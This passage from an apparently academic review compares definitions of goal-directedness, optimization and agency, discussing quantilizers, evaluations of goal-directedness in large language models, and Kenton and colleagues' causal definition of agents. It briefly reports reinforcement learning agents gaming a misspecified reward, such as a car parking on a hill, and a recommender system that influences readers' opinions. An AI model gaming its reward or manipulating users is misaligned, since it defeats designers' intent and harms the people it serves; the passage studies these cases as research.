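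A defender of the inclusion could deny that a system can pursue a goal while almost always failing to reach it. Shimi's *Focus* (2020) gives an example that makes this denial hard to defend. It seems reasonable to call AlphaGo goal-directed because it will eventually win, but it consistently loses to AlphaZero, a stronger program. AlphaGo chooses its moves in the same way whether it is playing AlphaZero or an opponent it can beat. If it has a goal only when it wins, then it loses that goal when its opponent improves enough to beat it. It is simpler to say that we can use the goal to predict what AlphaGo will attempt, and that to predict the result we also need to know how good its opponent is.

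One reply is to choose a weaker target, such as doing better than random play. If a player who moves at random beats an expert once in a million games and the novice does so once in fifty, the novice has made a win 20,000 times more likely but still loses 49 games out of 50. The novice's improvement counts under this standard, but the standard replaces Flint's definition with a comparison against a baseline. Filan's bottle cap would also meet it, since the cap does better than chance at keeping water in a bottle. The standard also wrongly excludes agents whose efforts backfire. An investor who trades every day to beat the market can end up, after fees, with less money than someone who picked shares at random and kept them.

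Another reply is to keep the target and narrow the basin. With two rooks against a lone king, a novice may know how to force checkmate whatever the opponent does, so the novice's victory is the target of an optimizing system that starts from those positions. But almost anything has a basin if the basin can be small enough, as the block in the Game of Life does. Some goals also have no basin, because no starting point leads to them. For centuries people had the goal of constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge, until a proof of 1882 implied that nobody could.

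Dovetail's version, in *Defining agents*, is that successful agents are optimizers. If "successful" means that an agent reaches its goal from many starting points despite obstacles, this is true almost by definition, but it gives up the claim that all agents are optimizers. This is also a practical problem, because Dovetail hopes to find agents by first looking for optimization. That method could miss a prisoner who has failed at every escape attempt but may get out as soon as the guards are careless. Still, this is the best of the three replies, because it openly excludes the cases that the others try to include by changing the target or the basin.

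### Attainable success and efficiency

The 2021 review divides competence into ideal accomplishment and efficiency. Ideal accomplishment is how far a system can get towards its goal, which in chess could mean its ability to win against a range of opponents. Efficiency is how fast the system moves towards the goal, which in chess could mean how few moves it needs to win. For a system that tries to collect as much utility as possible over time, the review describes both in terms of regret, the amount by which a result falls short of the best possible one. Ideal accomplishment concerns the lowest regret the system could achieve, and efficiency concerns the regret it actually has.

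Shimi, Campolo and Collman found that most writers tie goal-directedness only to efficiency. On Dennett's view, a good chess player and a bad one both want to win, but they differ in their beliefs about where each move will lead. Some ability is necessary, because a player who moved the pieces without knowing the rules would give an observer no evidence of wanting to win. Beyond that minimum, greater ability does not make the goal more real. Structural definitions do not require even that minimum, because they depend on whether there is a goal inside the system. Efficiency matters on Dennett's view because the intentional stance predicts behavior by assuming the system is rational, so the predictions get worse the more effort the system wastes, judged by its own beliefs and goals.

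Experiments on inferring goals give this view some support. The review cites an algorithm by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that models the observed system as a planner with limited rationality. In some cases the algorithm still identified which of a few candidate goals the system was pursuing.

Efficiency needs a standard of comparison, however. A novice who takes sixty moves to win a position that an expert would win in twenty is inefficient by the expert's standard, but may be doing as well as a novice can. The number of moves alone doesn't show whether this is so, but comparing the novice's actual regret with the lowest regret the novice could achieve does, because that minimum depends on the novice's own abilities.

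Kosoy's measure makes no such allowance. She proved that if two policies get their scores from the same goal and prior, the higher-scoring one achieves more expected utility. Let C be the number of bits needed to specify the goal and prior, and suppose policy A scores g and policy B scores less. By the definition of the score, every policy that does at least as well as A takes at least g + C bits to describe. Because B scores less than g, some policy that does at least as well as B takes fewer than g + C bits. That policy must do worse than A, so B must too. By this measure the novice is less goal-directed than a grandmaster with the same goal and prior, however hard the novice tries.

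### Quantilizers

Designers can also build a system to stop short of the best result. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people would perform each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base distribution. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that with q = 1 the system imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it always chooses the best action that the distribution contains.

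Suppose human traders use 1,000 strategies equally often. A maximizer picks the one with the highest expected profit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of the best 100, with equal probability. If the most profitable strategy would also crash the market, the maximizer always causes a crash, the quantilizer does so one time in 100, and a human trader one time in 1,000. In general, a quantilizer chooses an action at most 1/q times as often as it occurs in the base distribution (here, the human traders' choices). Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times as high, if harm is never negative. MIRI warns in *New paper* (2015) that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the limits multiply, so over ten successive choices with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution.

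Quantilizers can be used to test whether more goal-directedness means more optimization, because lowering q makes a quantilizer optimize harder without changing its utility function. By Yudkowsky's measure, with the traders' habits as the baseline, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 exerts at least log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the maximizer exerts about 10 bits. MEG ranks them in the same order. The quantilizer chooses at random among 100 of the 1,000 strategies, so even the best possible prediction of its choice beats a uniform guess by only 3.3 bits, and its MEG score cannot be higher than that. A maximizer with a single best strategy scores about 10 bits.

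Structural definitions give a different answer. The quantilizer and the maximizer rank strategies by the same objective and differ only in how they use the ranking. Both search for options that score high, so both are optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. On this view, optimization power can rise, here from as little as 3.3 bits to about 10, while the goal and the search for it stay the same. Shimi, Campolo and Collman read quantilizers as an attempt to reduce efficiency while preserving ideal accomplishment. If that works, a system may not need to be very efficient to achieve its goal, and the link between efficiency and goal-directedness looks weaker.

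Carey compared imitators, quantilizers and reinforcement learning agents on three simulated tasks in which the reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a car to reach a finish line quickly, but the reward was for being further to the right. The reinforcement learning agent parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agents earned high reward but did badly by the designer's standard, and the quantilizers did better by that standard. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, with q = 0.01.

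The claim that more goal-directed systems optimize more must therefore refer to a single goal. The parked car is highly directed at moving right but barely directed at finishing. Even when measured by the stated reward, more selective quantilizers, those with lower values of q, did not always do better. They earned higher rewards in the car and robot tasks, but there was no clear trend in a pinball game. This may be partly because the pinball quantilizers learned by copying the best of 380 recorded human games, so the more selective ones had fewer games to learn from.

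A modest aim can also lead to a lot of optimization. A satisficer accepts any action that meets some threshold of expected utility, and building a maximizer may be an effective way to meet it. A quantilizer is less likely to build one if that action is rare in its base distribution.

### Separating ability from pursuit in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned the comparison between actual and attainable performance into an experiment on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. For a policy π with relevant capabilities c,

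GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_πc] − E[R_π₀]).

Here R is the total reward on the task, π₀ chooses actions at random, and the maximum covers all policies with capability level c. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks took place in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

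| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities with a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | The same three, and building a requested arrangement |
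| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the environment replaced an action with a random one 20% of the time and added a distracting passage from Wikipedia to 20% of its replies.

Everitt and colleagues worked out how well a model would do in Information Gathering if it fully used its abilities. They first recorded the model's errors when its only task was to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the larger task 10,000 times, each time adding errors from that record to the true heights, picking the two blocks that seemed tallest, and noting the tower's true height.

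With four blocks, for example, two random blocks make a tower 15 centimetres tall on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 but averages only 16.2. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately, and could average at most 16.2, scores 1 for the same towers. The novice who plays as well as a novice can is like this second model.

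Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with a shortfall too small to be certain of. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the results, reports that those two scored over 95% and even GPT-4 over 70%. It concludes that the measure is mostly saturated, so these tasks could not show whether later models are more goal-directed.

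Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built poor towers without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built requested arrangements almost perfectly but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, which gave them lower scores for goal-directedness.

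Across the eight models, goal-directedness was only weakly related to task performance. If goal-directedness means making full use of one's abilities, this is evidence against the claim that more goal-directed systems always achieve more. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks, which suggests that the score doesn't just reflect the details of one task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on Information Gathering, but it still performed far below what its abilities would allow.

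### What the scores assume

Language models can become less accurate in long conversations, which might look like a lack of effort. To check for this effect, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

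A missing ability that none of the separate tests covers is harder to rule out. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always knew the right general approach, although some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. But a model can know that it should measure the blocks without knowing how many measurements a particular decision needs. Similarly, a chess player solving a puzzle knows that there is a good move to find. A player who misses the same move in a real game, without that knowledge, may want to win just as much.

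The separate tests also measure effort along with ability. In one height test, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three readings, whose average was 0.2 centimetres from the true height, though it could have taken more without penalty. The score therefore compares a model's effort on a large task with its effort on a small one, and a model that makes equally little effort on both could score 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small tasks need less goal-directedness. They also excluded runs in which a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, which may have made the weaker models look better than they are.

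A low score also does not show that a model lacks goals, because the experiment measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may have trained the model to give short answers or finish quickly, and it may be putting those aims ahead of the towers.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) approached the same problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by changing the task and looking inside the model. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square in 300 grids. It chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. That could reflect limited ability, so they also tried changes that leave the difficulty the same, such as rotating or reflecting the grid. These changes did not significantly affect its performance.

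In another version of the task, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, since the task was easier without the door. The model may have been distracted from its goal, or it may have wrongly believed that the key would help, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

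Examining the network can help separate mistaken beliefs from weak pursuit of a goal. Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. If a model's map puts the goal on the wrong side of a wall, a move that looks aimless on the real grid may be a sensible way to pursue the goal.

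### Verdicts on the six systems

The table applies Everitt and colleagues' definition to the six systems, taking as given the goals that earlier sections ascribed to them. "Own verdict" and "application" mean what they did before.

| System | Goal-directedness score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Undefined (application) | It has no choices, so full use of its abilities and random choice give the same result |
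| Thermostat | 1 (application) | It always makes full use of its sensor and switch |
| Growing tree | Unknown (application) | It is unclear how to test the abilities involved in growth separately |
| Program for √2 | 1, if its ability is to apply its update rule (application) | It applies the rule in full at every step |
| Novice chess player | Close to 1 when playing as well as a novice can (own verdict, on agents with limited abilities) | Losing does not lower the score if the novice could not have done better |
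| Trained policy that no longer learns | Varies (own verdict, on language models) | The models differed in how fully they used their abilities |

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could in theory handle their example of a stone that cannot move, because the stone's inability to move would limit what counts as optimal behaviour. But the fraction's numerator and denominator are both zero for the stone, the ball and a mouse in a grid without cheese, so none of them has a score.

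The thermostat scores 1 because it cannot use less than its full abilities. The definition measures how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given, so a score of 1 is informative only about a system that could have done less.

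## Agency as adaptation to the consequences of action

A thermostat switches on a heater when the room is too cold. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on, and the room gets colder. A person working the heater by hand would notice and stop. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a definition of agency on this difference. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

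The proposal elaborates Dennett's idea that reasons move agents to act. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring the most profit, so it would probably change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition is behavioural because it does not require search or a stored goal, but it depends on what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise.

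### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues make the definition precise with causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first affects the second while everything else stays fixed. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. One arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

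This graph shows which variables affect which others in a single run, but the definition concerns what happens when the rules relating them change. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes.

| Ordinary variable | Mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| The mouse's choice, left or right | The mouse's decision rule |
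| The mouse's position afterwards | p, the chance that it moves as intended |
| Whether it gets the cheese | q, the chance that the cheese is on the right |

Going right succeeds if the mouse moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds 30% of the time. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the success rates for left and right swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. The graph then needs an arrow from q, the distribution of the cheese, to the decision rule. This arrow runs backwards compared with those between the ordinary variables, because the distribution comes after the choice but influences how the mouse chooses.

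In general, right is better than left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 at the start and −0.4 after the cheese has moved. The best choice also reverses if p falls below one half, because the mouse then usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. But if p falls only to 0.6, right still succeeds 58% of the time and the mouse has no reason to change. An experimenter who made the ice only slightly more slippery could wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt.

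The mouse must also have a chance to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the ice repeatedly. If the cheese has moved in every run, the mouse can learn this, and a mouse that keeps going right has failed to adapt. If someone moves the cheese only once, without warning, going right doesn't show a failure to adapt.

Two further experiments show what the adaptation is for. In the first, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, so that the mouse's position no longer matters. The mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The second removes every effect of the mouse's choice. If the mouse's decision rule still responded to the distribution of cheese, the response would not be for the sake of the cheese. Similarly, a wooden door sticks more in a damp climate, but it would do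 so even if nothing depended on whether it opened. Kenton and colleagues count a variable as a decision only if its mechanism responds to something downstream and stops responding when the variable has no effects.

They prove that this procedure recovers exactly the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally, that they break ties in a fixed order, and that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Few real agents always choose optimally. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds a decision if experimenters can change something the agent cares about enough, in a way the agent can respond to, but it may also report decisions where there are none.

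### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. No other object would reduce the flow of water more, but the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so they do not count it as an agent.

They use the rock to argue against Orseau and colleagues' definition, which they take to be that a system is an agent if a goal gives a short description of its behaviour. They argue that this approach may mistake an accidentally optimal object for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They add that it cannot work when there is little behaviour to describe. A single choice between left and right takes one bit to write down, and no goal has a shorter description.

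The second criticism is sound, but the rock is a poor counterexample to Orseau and colleagues' calculation. They compare goals with mechanical explanations, and "it stays where it is" explains the rock at least as well as a wish to block the pipe. A better counterexample needs complicated behaviour. Suppose a toy car plays back a recording of the forty turns that took another car out of a maze. The goal of getting out explains those turns much more briefly than a list of them, but if someone moves a wall, the toy car drives into it. An observer who compressed the car's behaviour in many different mazes would also notice this failure. Kenton and colleagues' definition therefore has the advantage of requiring the observer to change the world and watch what happens.

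### Systems and the processes that create them

The recording works because another car found the way out, so one could test the toy car alone or together with the process that made the recording. Kenton and colleagues say that their verdict on borderline cases depends on this choice. A thermostat on its own is not an agent, since it would not respond if the heater were changed to cool the room. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about that change, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

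By this criterion, almost any artefact belongs to an agent if the boundary of the system includes its maker. The designer of a bottle cap would have made it wider for a wider bottle, and a plumber who chose the rock to fit the pipe would have chosen a larger one for a larger pipe. In a critique of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems and will find it strange to count a system together with its creation process as an agent. The classification is more reasonable as a claim about where the adaptation happens. The thermostat suits its heater because its designers adapted it to the heater, and including them in the system does not give the thermostat itself a new property. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

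The same question arises for living things. Ryan Carey, a researcher, commented on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which presents the paper. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He thought the ant's behaviour was probably similar. Everitt hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which can adapt to a new environment without anyone or anything redesigning them. This would include humans but probably not the ant.

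Timescale offers another way to treat these cases. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), a later essay by several of the same researchers, describes adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. Following Dennett, the essay distinguishes agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. It ranks a human as more agentic than a fish, and a fish as more agentic than a thermostat. But it also lists other dimensions, such as how many options a system has, and these can rank systems differently. AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than a human does but has far fewer options.

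### What counts as a change of policy

A frozen policy can look as if it adapts. Suppose a trained network always steers a mouse towards the cheese. If someone moves the cheese, the mouse goes to the new place, but the network is still following the same rule. If someone reverses the controls, so that "left" moves the mouse right, the network will keep steering towards the cheese's side and the mouse will miss it every time. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, this network is not an agent, because its policy does not adapt when its actions have different effects.

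A second network might remember the last few rounds and have learned during training to try the opposite direction when its moves have the wrong effect. If the controls were reversed, it would miss the cheese a few times and then start getting it, without any change to its weights. If "policy" means the full rule from everything the network has observed to what it does, the policy has not changed, and the network is not an agent. But if it means how the network acts in a given round, the policy has changed because of the consequences of acting. Language models are examples of the second kind of system, since people can teach them some things in a prompt without changing their weights. *Agency from a causal perspective* tentatively puts them at the highest of Dennett's four levels for this reason.

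The stricter meaning would exclude humans, whom Kenton and colleagues regard as the clearest example of agents. One could describe a person's whole life as a single fixed rule from experiences to actions, and that rule would not change when the person learned something. Kenton and colleagues therefore need the looser meaning, which also makes some frozen networks agents.

However, someone then has to decide which changes are changes of policy and which are only responses to what has just happened. Everitt recommends the paper's treatment of repeated choices. In its example, a learner chooses between slot machines over several rounds and receives a reward in each. How it chooses in the second round depends on the reward in the first. Merging the rounds turns this dependence into an arrow from the way the machines pay out to the learner's decision rule. The division into ordinary variables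 and mechanisms then follows from the repetition. This works less well for a decision made only once, such as whether to emigrate. Leventov adds that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others who know this will take it into account, so the division can fail even within one round.

Carey concluded that the definition shows the difficulty of identifying agents more than a way to identify them. Everitt largely accepted this. He valued the experiments because someone could run them in principle, which makes arguments about agency more precise.

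### Agency without goal-directed behaviour, and the reverse

A system can behave in a goal-directed way without being an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. The thermostat has the maximal MEG score for keeping the room near the set temperature, but it is not an agent because it would switch in the same way if the heater cooled the room. The frozen network that goes towards visible cheese is another example.

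A system can also be an agent when its behaviour gives no sign of a goal. If p is exactly 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chooses. Its choices can't affect whether it gets the cheese, so its MEG score for that goal is zero. But the mouse is still an agent, because it would start choosing the side with more cheese if the ice became less slippery and it learned of the change.

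If goal-directedness depends on behaviour in one environment and agency depends on how behaviour would change between environments, neither concept includes the other. The two concepts are much more similar if goal-directedness also depends on what would happen in other environments. *Agency from a causal perspective* interprets agency as goal-directedness, and Kenton and colleagues propose adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something or does so only incidentally.

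One of their examples is a system that recommends articles. To stop it from manipulating readers, designers might reward it only for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader's original opinions. But if they fit this model to past clicks, it will partly reflect how earlier recommendations changed people's opinions. If articles affected opinions differently, the model would be different, and so would the recommendations. By the adaptation test, the system is therefore influencing its readers in a goal-directed way, even though nobody rewards it directly for this.

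### How the choice of variables moves an agent

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether they classify something as an agent depends on which variables an observer includes in the model. They give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correct readings |
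| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | The right kind of thermometer |

These models do not contradict each other. In the model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is how people build an instrument from that blueprint. If the blueprint is left out, the mechanism also covers the designer's choice, so the decision appears to be in the thermometer.

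The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor tries to take the action with the highest estimate. Neither aims at reward, because the critic aims at accurate estimates and the actor at high ones. In a detailed model, the actor and critic are separate agents, but a coarser model that leaves out the estimates has a single agent that aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

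Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain why in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They work out when a simpler model faithfully represents a more detailed one that contains agents, and show that the single-agent model does so here. They also prove that non-trivial agency cannot emerge only in the simpler model. zac_kenton similarly expected a coarser description to preserve whether a system contains any agency, but not necessarily the number of agents or where their decisions are located. A coarse model can still miss an agent, for instance if it leaves out everything the agent's decisions affect.

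### Four conditions, each relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame, a set of prior choices that they regard as arbitrary. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

The first condition is that an agent is an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or part of the environment. In a learning system built on a neural network, the boundary might enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a result that the optimal policy can change with the boundary. One can object that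 choosing a boundary only determines which thing is being described. A van weighs more with its trailer than without it, but that doesn't make weight a matter of perspective. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and rely on the other three conditions as well.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not act. To show that this condition depends on a frame, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who claim that an agent can appear under one plausible choice of variables but not under another. The thermometer example does not establish this, because all three models contain a decision and differ only in where it is. *Agency from a causal perspective* has a more suitable example, in which Mr Jones waters his grass with a sprinkler and a model contains only the sprinkler and the grass.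 If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in this model, but he may have plenty in a model that includes his walks around the garden. Even so, one could describe this without mentioning frames, by saying that he has lost control over the grass but not over his legs.

The argument is strongest for the condition that an agent has goals or norms. As in Shah's objection to utility functions, any behaviour fits some goal, and an observer can say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. The choice of principle need not be arbitrary, since one may be better than another. Abel and colleagues say that it is unclear which ways of choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest predictive power as one possible criterion. If it is a good one, it rules out many frames.

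Jørgensen and colleagues propose one such principle, that a non-trivial agent's policy must differ between at least two contexts. Any variable is trivially an agent if its utility is constant, because every response is then equally good. Their requirement excludes the rock, but taken literally, it means the wooden door counts as a non-trivial agent. The door responds to a push differently in damp and dry climates, and with a constant utility both responses are optimal. Kenton and colleagues' requirement that the response disappear when it has no effects would exclude the door.

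*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) instead requires an agent to determine its own goals or norms, and presents an explanation of how agents initiate action as more promising than the intentional stance. Whether a thermostat has goals would then be a fact about the thermostat, and presumably it has none, since its owner sets the temperature. An observer would still have to decide what belongs to the system before asking whether it determines its own goals or norms.

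The last condition is that an agent adapts its behaviour in light of its goals. Abel and colleagues note that a fixed policy produces different actions in different situations. This is adaptation if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change. Both descriptions are true of the frozen network and the cheese, because one is about the network's output and the other is about its rule. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the rule changes, which an observer can determine by experiment.

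Abel and colleagues then conclude that agency depends on a frame because the conditions that make it up do, but this does not follow automatically. A system could have a goal only in frame 1 and adapt only in frame 2. Each condition would then depend on the frame, but the system would not be an agent in either. The conclusion follows if the choices that make up a frame are independent, since an observer can then make every choice generously and get an agent, or make one strictly and get none. They are not fully independent, because the boundary determines what counts as an input, an output or a change in the rule. Abel and colleagues say that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Their argument makes it likely that many borderline systems are agents in some frames and not in others. It is less convincing for humans, who count as agents in nearly any frame that people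 would have reason to use.

### Inclusion claims within a frame

If agency depends on a frame, then "every agent is an optimizer" is incomplete. Let x be a physical situation, such as a room with a thermostat, and let f be a frame, which specifies the system's boundary, its variables, and what counts as a goal or a change. Write A_f(x) if the system that f picks out in x is an agent, and O_f(x) if it is an optimizer. The claim could mean any of the following.

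- In every frame: for all f and all x, if A_f(x) then O_f(x).
- In some frame: there is an f such that for all x, if A_f(x) then O_f(x).
- In a particular shared frame: for a stated f and all x, if A_f(x) then O_f(x).
- Across frames: for all f, g and x, if A_f(x) then O_g(x).

The claim about some frame is too easy to satisfy. A frame whose only variable is the mouse's choice contains no agents, because it leaves out everything the choice could affect, so any claim about all agents is true in that frame for lack of counterexamples. The claim across frames is too demanding, because someone can refute it by choosing one frame in which a system counts as an agent and another in which it doesn't count as an optimizer.

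People making the claim can easily mix definitions from different frameworks by accident. The following table uses Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency as adaptation, and Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that an optimizer search internally.

| Boundary | Agent | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | No | No |
| Thermostat with its designers | Yes | Yes, if the designers compare possible designs |

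The thermostat is not a counterexample to the claim that all agents are optimizers, as long as the system's boundary is drawn consistently. A thermostat counts as an agent because of how it came about, which puts its designers inside the boundary, and the system then includes their search. If the designers are left out, the thermostat does not search, but it is not an agent either.

The thermostat refutes the claim that every system with goal-directed behaviour is an agent in every frame. When the frame includes only the device, the thermostat has a maximal MEG score but fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If the frame also includes the thermostat's creation by its designers, the thermostat passes the test, so it is not a counterexample for such frames.

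A theory can depend on a frame and still give definite results. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to a frame, a set of choices that includes what counts as outside the system and the period over which its actions can make a difference. It denies that this dependence is an arbitrary effect of the observer, because the choices are part of specifying the level of description, and it compares systems only when their frames match. Claims that one category includes another also require matching frames, but this is harder when the categories' definitions require different choices. For example, Flint's definition requires a basin and a target set, while Kenton and colleagues' requires a division between variables and mechanisms. A shared frame must specify all of these for the same physical situation.

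### Verdicts on the six systems

The table applies Kenton and colleagues' definition with two boundaries. "Own verdict" and "application" have the same meaning as before.

| System | Agent by itself | Agent together with what created it |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No (application) | No, unless someone shaped the valley for it (application) |
| Thermostat | No (own verdict) | Yes (own verdict) |
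| Growing tree | No (application) | Yes, with evolution (application) |
| Program for √2 | No (application) | Yes, with its programmer (application) |
| Novice chess player | Yes (own verdict, on humans) | Yes (application) |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | In general, no (own verdict) | Yes, with its training process (own verdict) |

If someone digs a deeper valley next to the first, a ball released on the new slope will roll to the new bottom, but it will obey the same laws of motion as before. A tree would probably keep growing towards light even if this no longer brought it more light. Similarly, the program for √2 would not correct for a fault that reversed the effect of each step. An estimate of 1 would become 0.996 and then drift towards zero.

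The novice would adapt at once if someone announced that the first player to lose all their pieces wins. The novice might give pieces away badly but would still meet the informal definition, which requires only that the policy change in response to the new consequences. The proof that Kenton and colleagues' procedure works assumes optimal play, so it does not cover the novice.

Abel and colleagues would add that the table depends on how adaptation is defined as well as on where the boundary is drawn. In the table, only a change of rule counts as adaptation. If any change of output counted, the thermostat, the tree and the program would all adapt, and whether they were agents would depend on the remaining three conditions.

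## Agency as wider than, narrower than or the same as goal-directedness

A thermostat by itself is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, although the goal of keeping a room warm predicts its switching very well. The same thermostat is an agent under the definition in the most widely used AI textbook, which leaves open whether it has a goal. The verdicts differ because the definitions reflect different views of how agency relates to goal-directedness, not because of any factual disagreement about thermostats. Some writers treat goal-directedness as narrower than agency, some as the same thing, some as one ingredient of agency, and some as the wider concept.

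### Anything that perceives and acts

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The definition is so broad that, as Russell and Norvig concede, one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that perceives "2 + 2 =" and acts by displaying 4, though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

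They then classify agents by what an agent uses to choose its actions.

- A simple reflex agent uses only what it perceives at the moment. A robot vacuum cleaner that sucks when it detects dirt and otherwise moves on is an example.
- A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of things it can't currently perceive, such as which rooms it has cleaned, but it still follows rules of the form "in this situation, do that".
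- A goal-based agent has a description of the outcome it should bring about, and predicts what its actions would do in order to find some that lead there.
- A utility-based agent scores outcomes, so it can also choose between a fast route to its goal and a safe one.

Designers can add learning to any of these. Since only some agents are goal-based, goal-directedness in this sense is strictly narrower than agency.

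"Goal-based" describes an agent's structure, however, and a behavioural definition can count a system as goal-directed even if it contains no goal. The reflex vacuum cleaner contains no goal, but "it is trying to get the floor clean" predicts its actions well. Agency is still the wider concept, because some agents have no goal even by a behavioural definition. Consider a toy robot that turns left or right at random whenever it bumps into something. It perceives and acts, but no goal predicts its turns better than a guess would.

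### Two words for one concept

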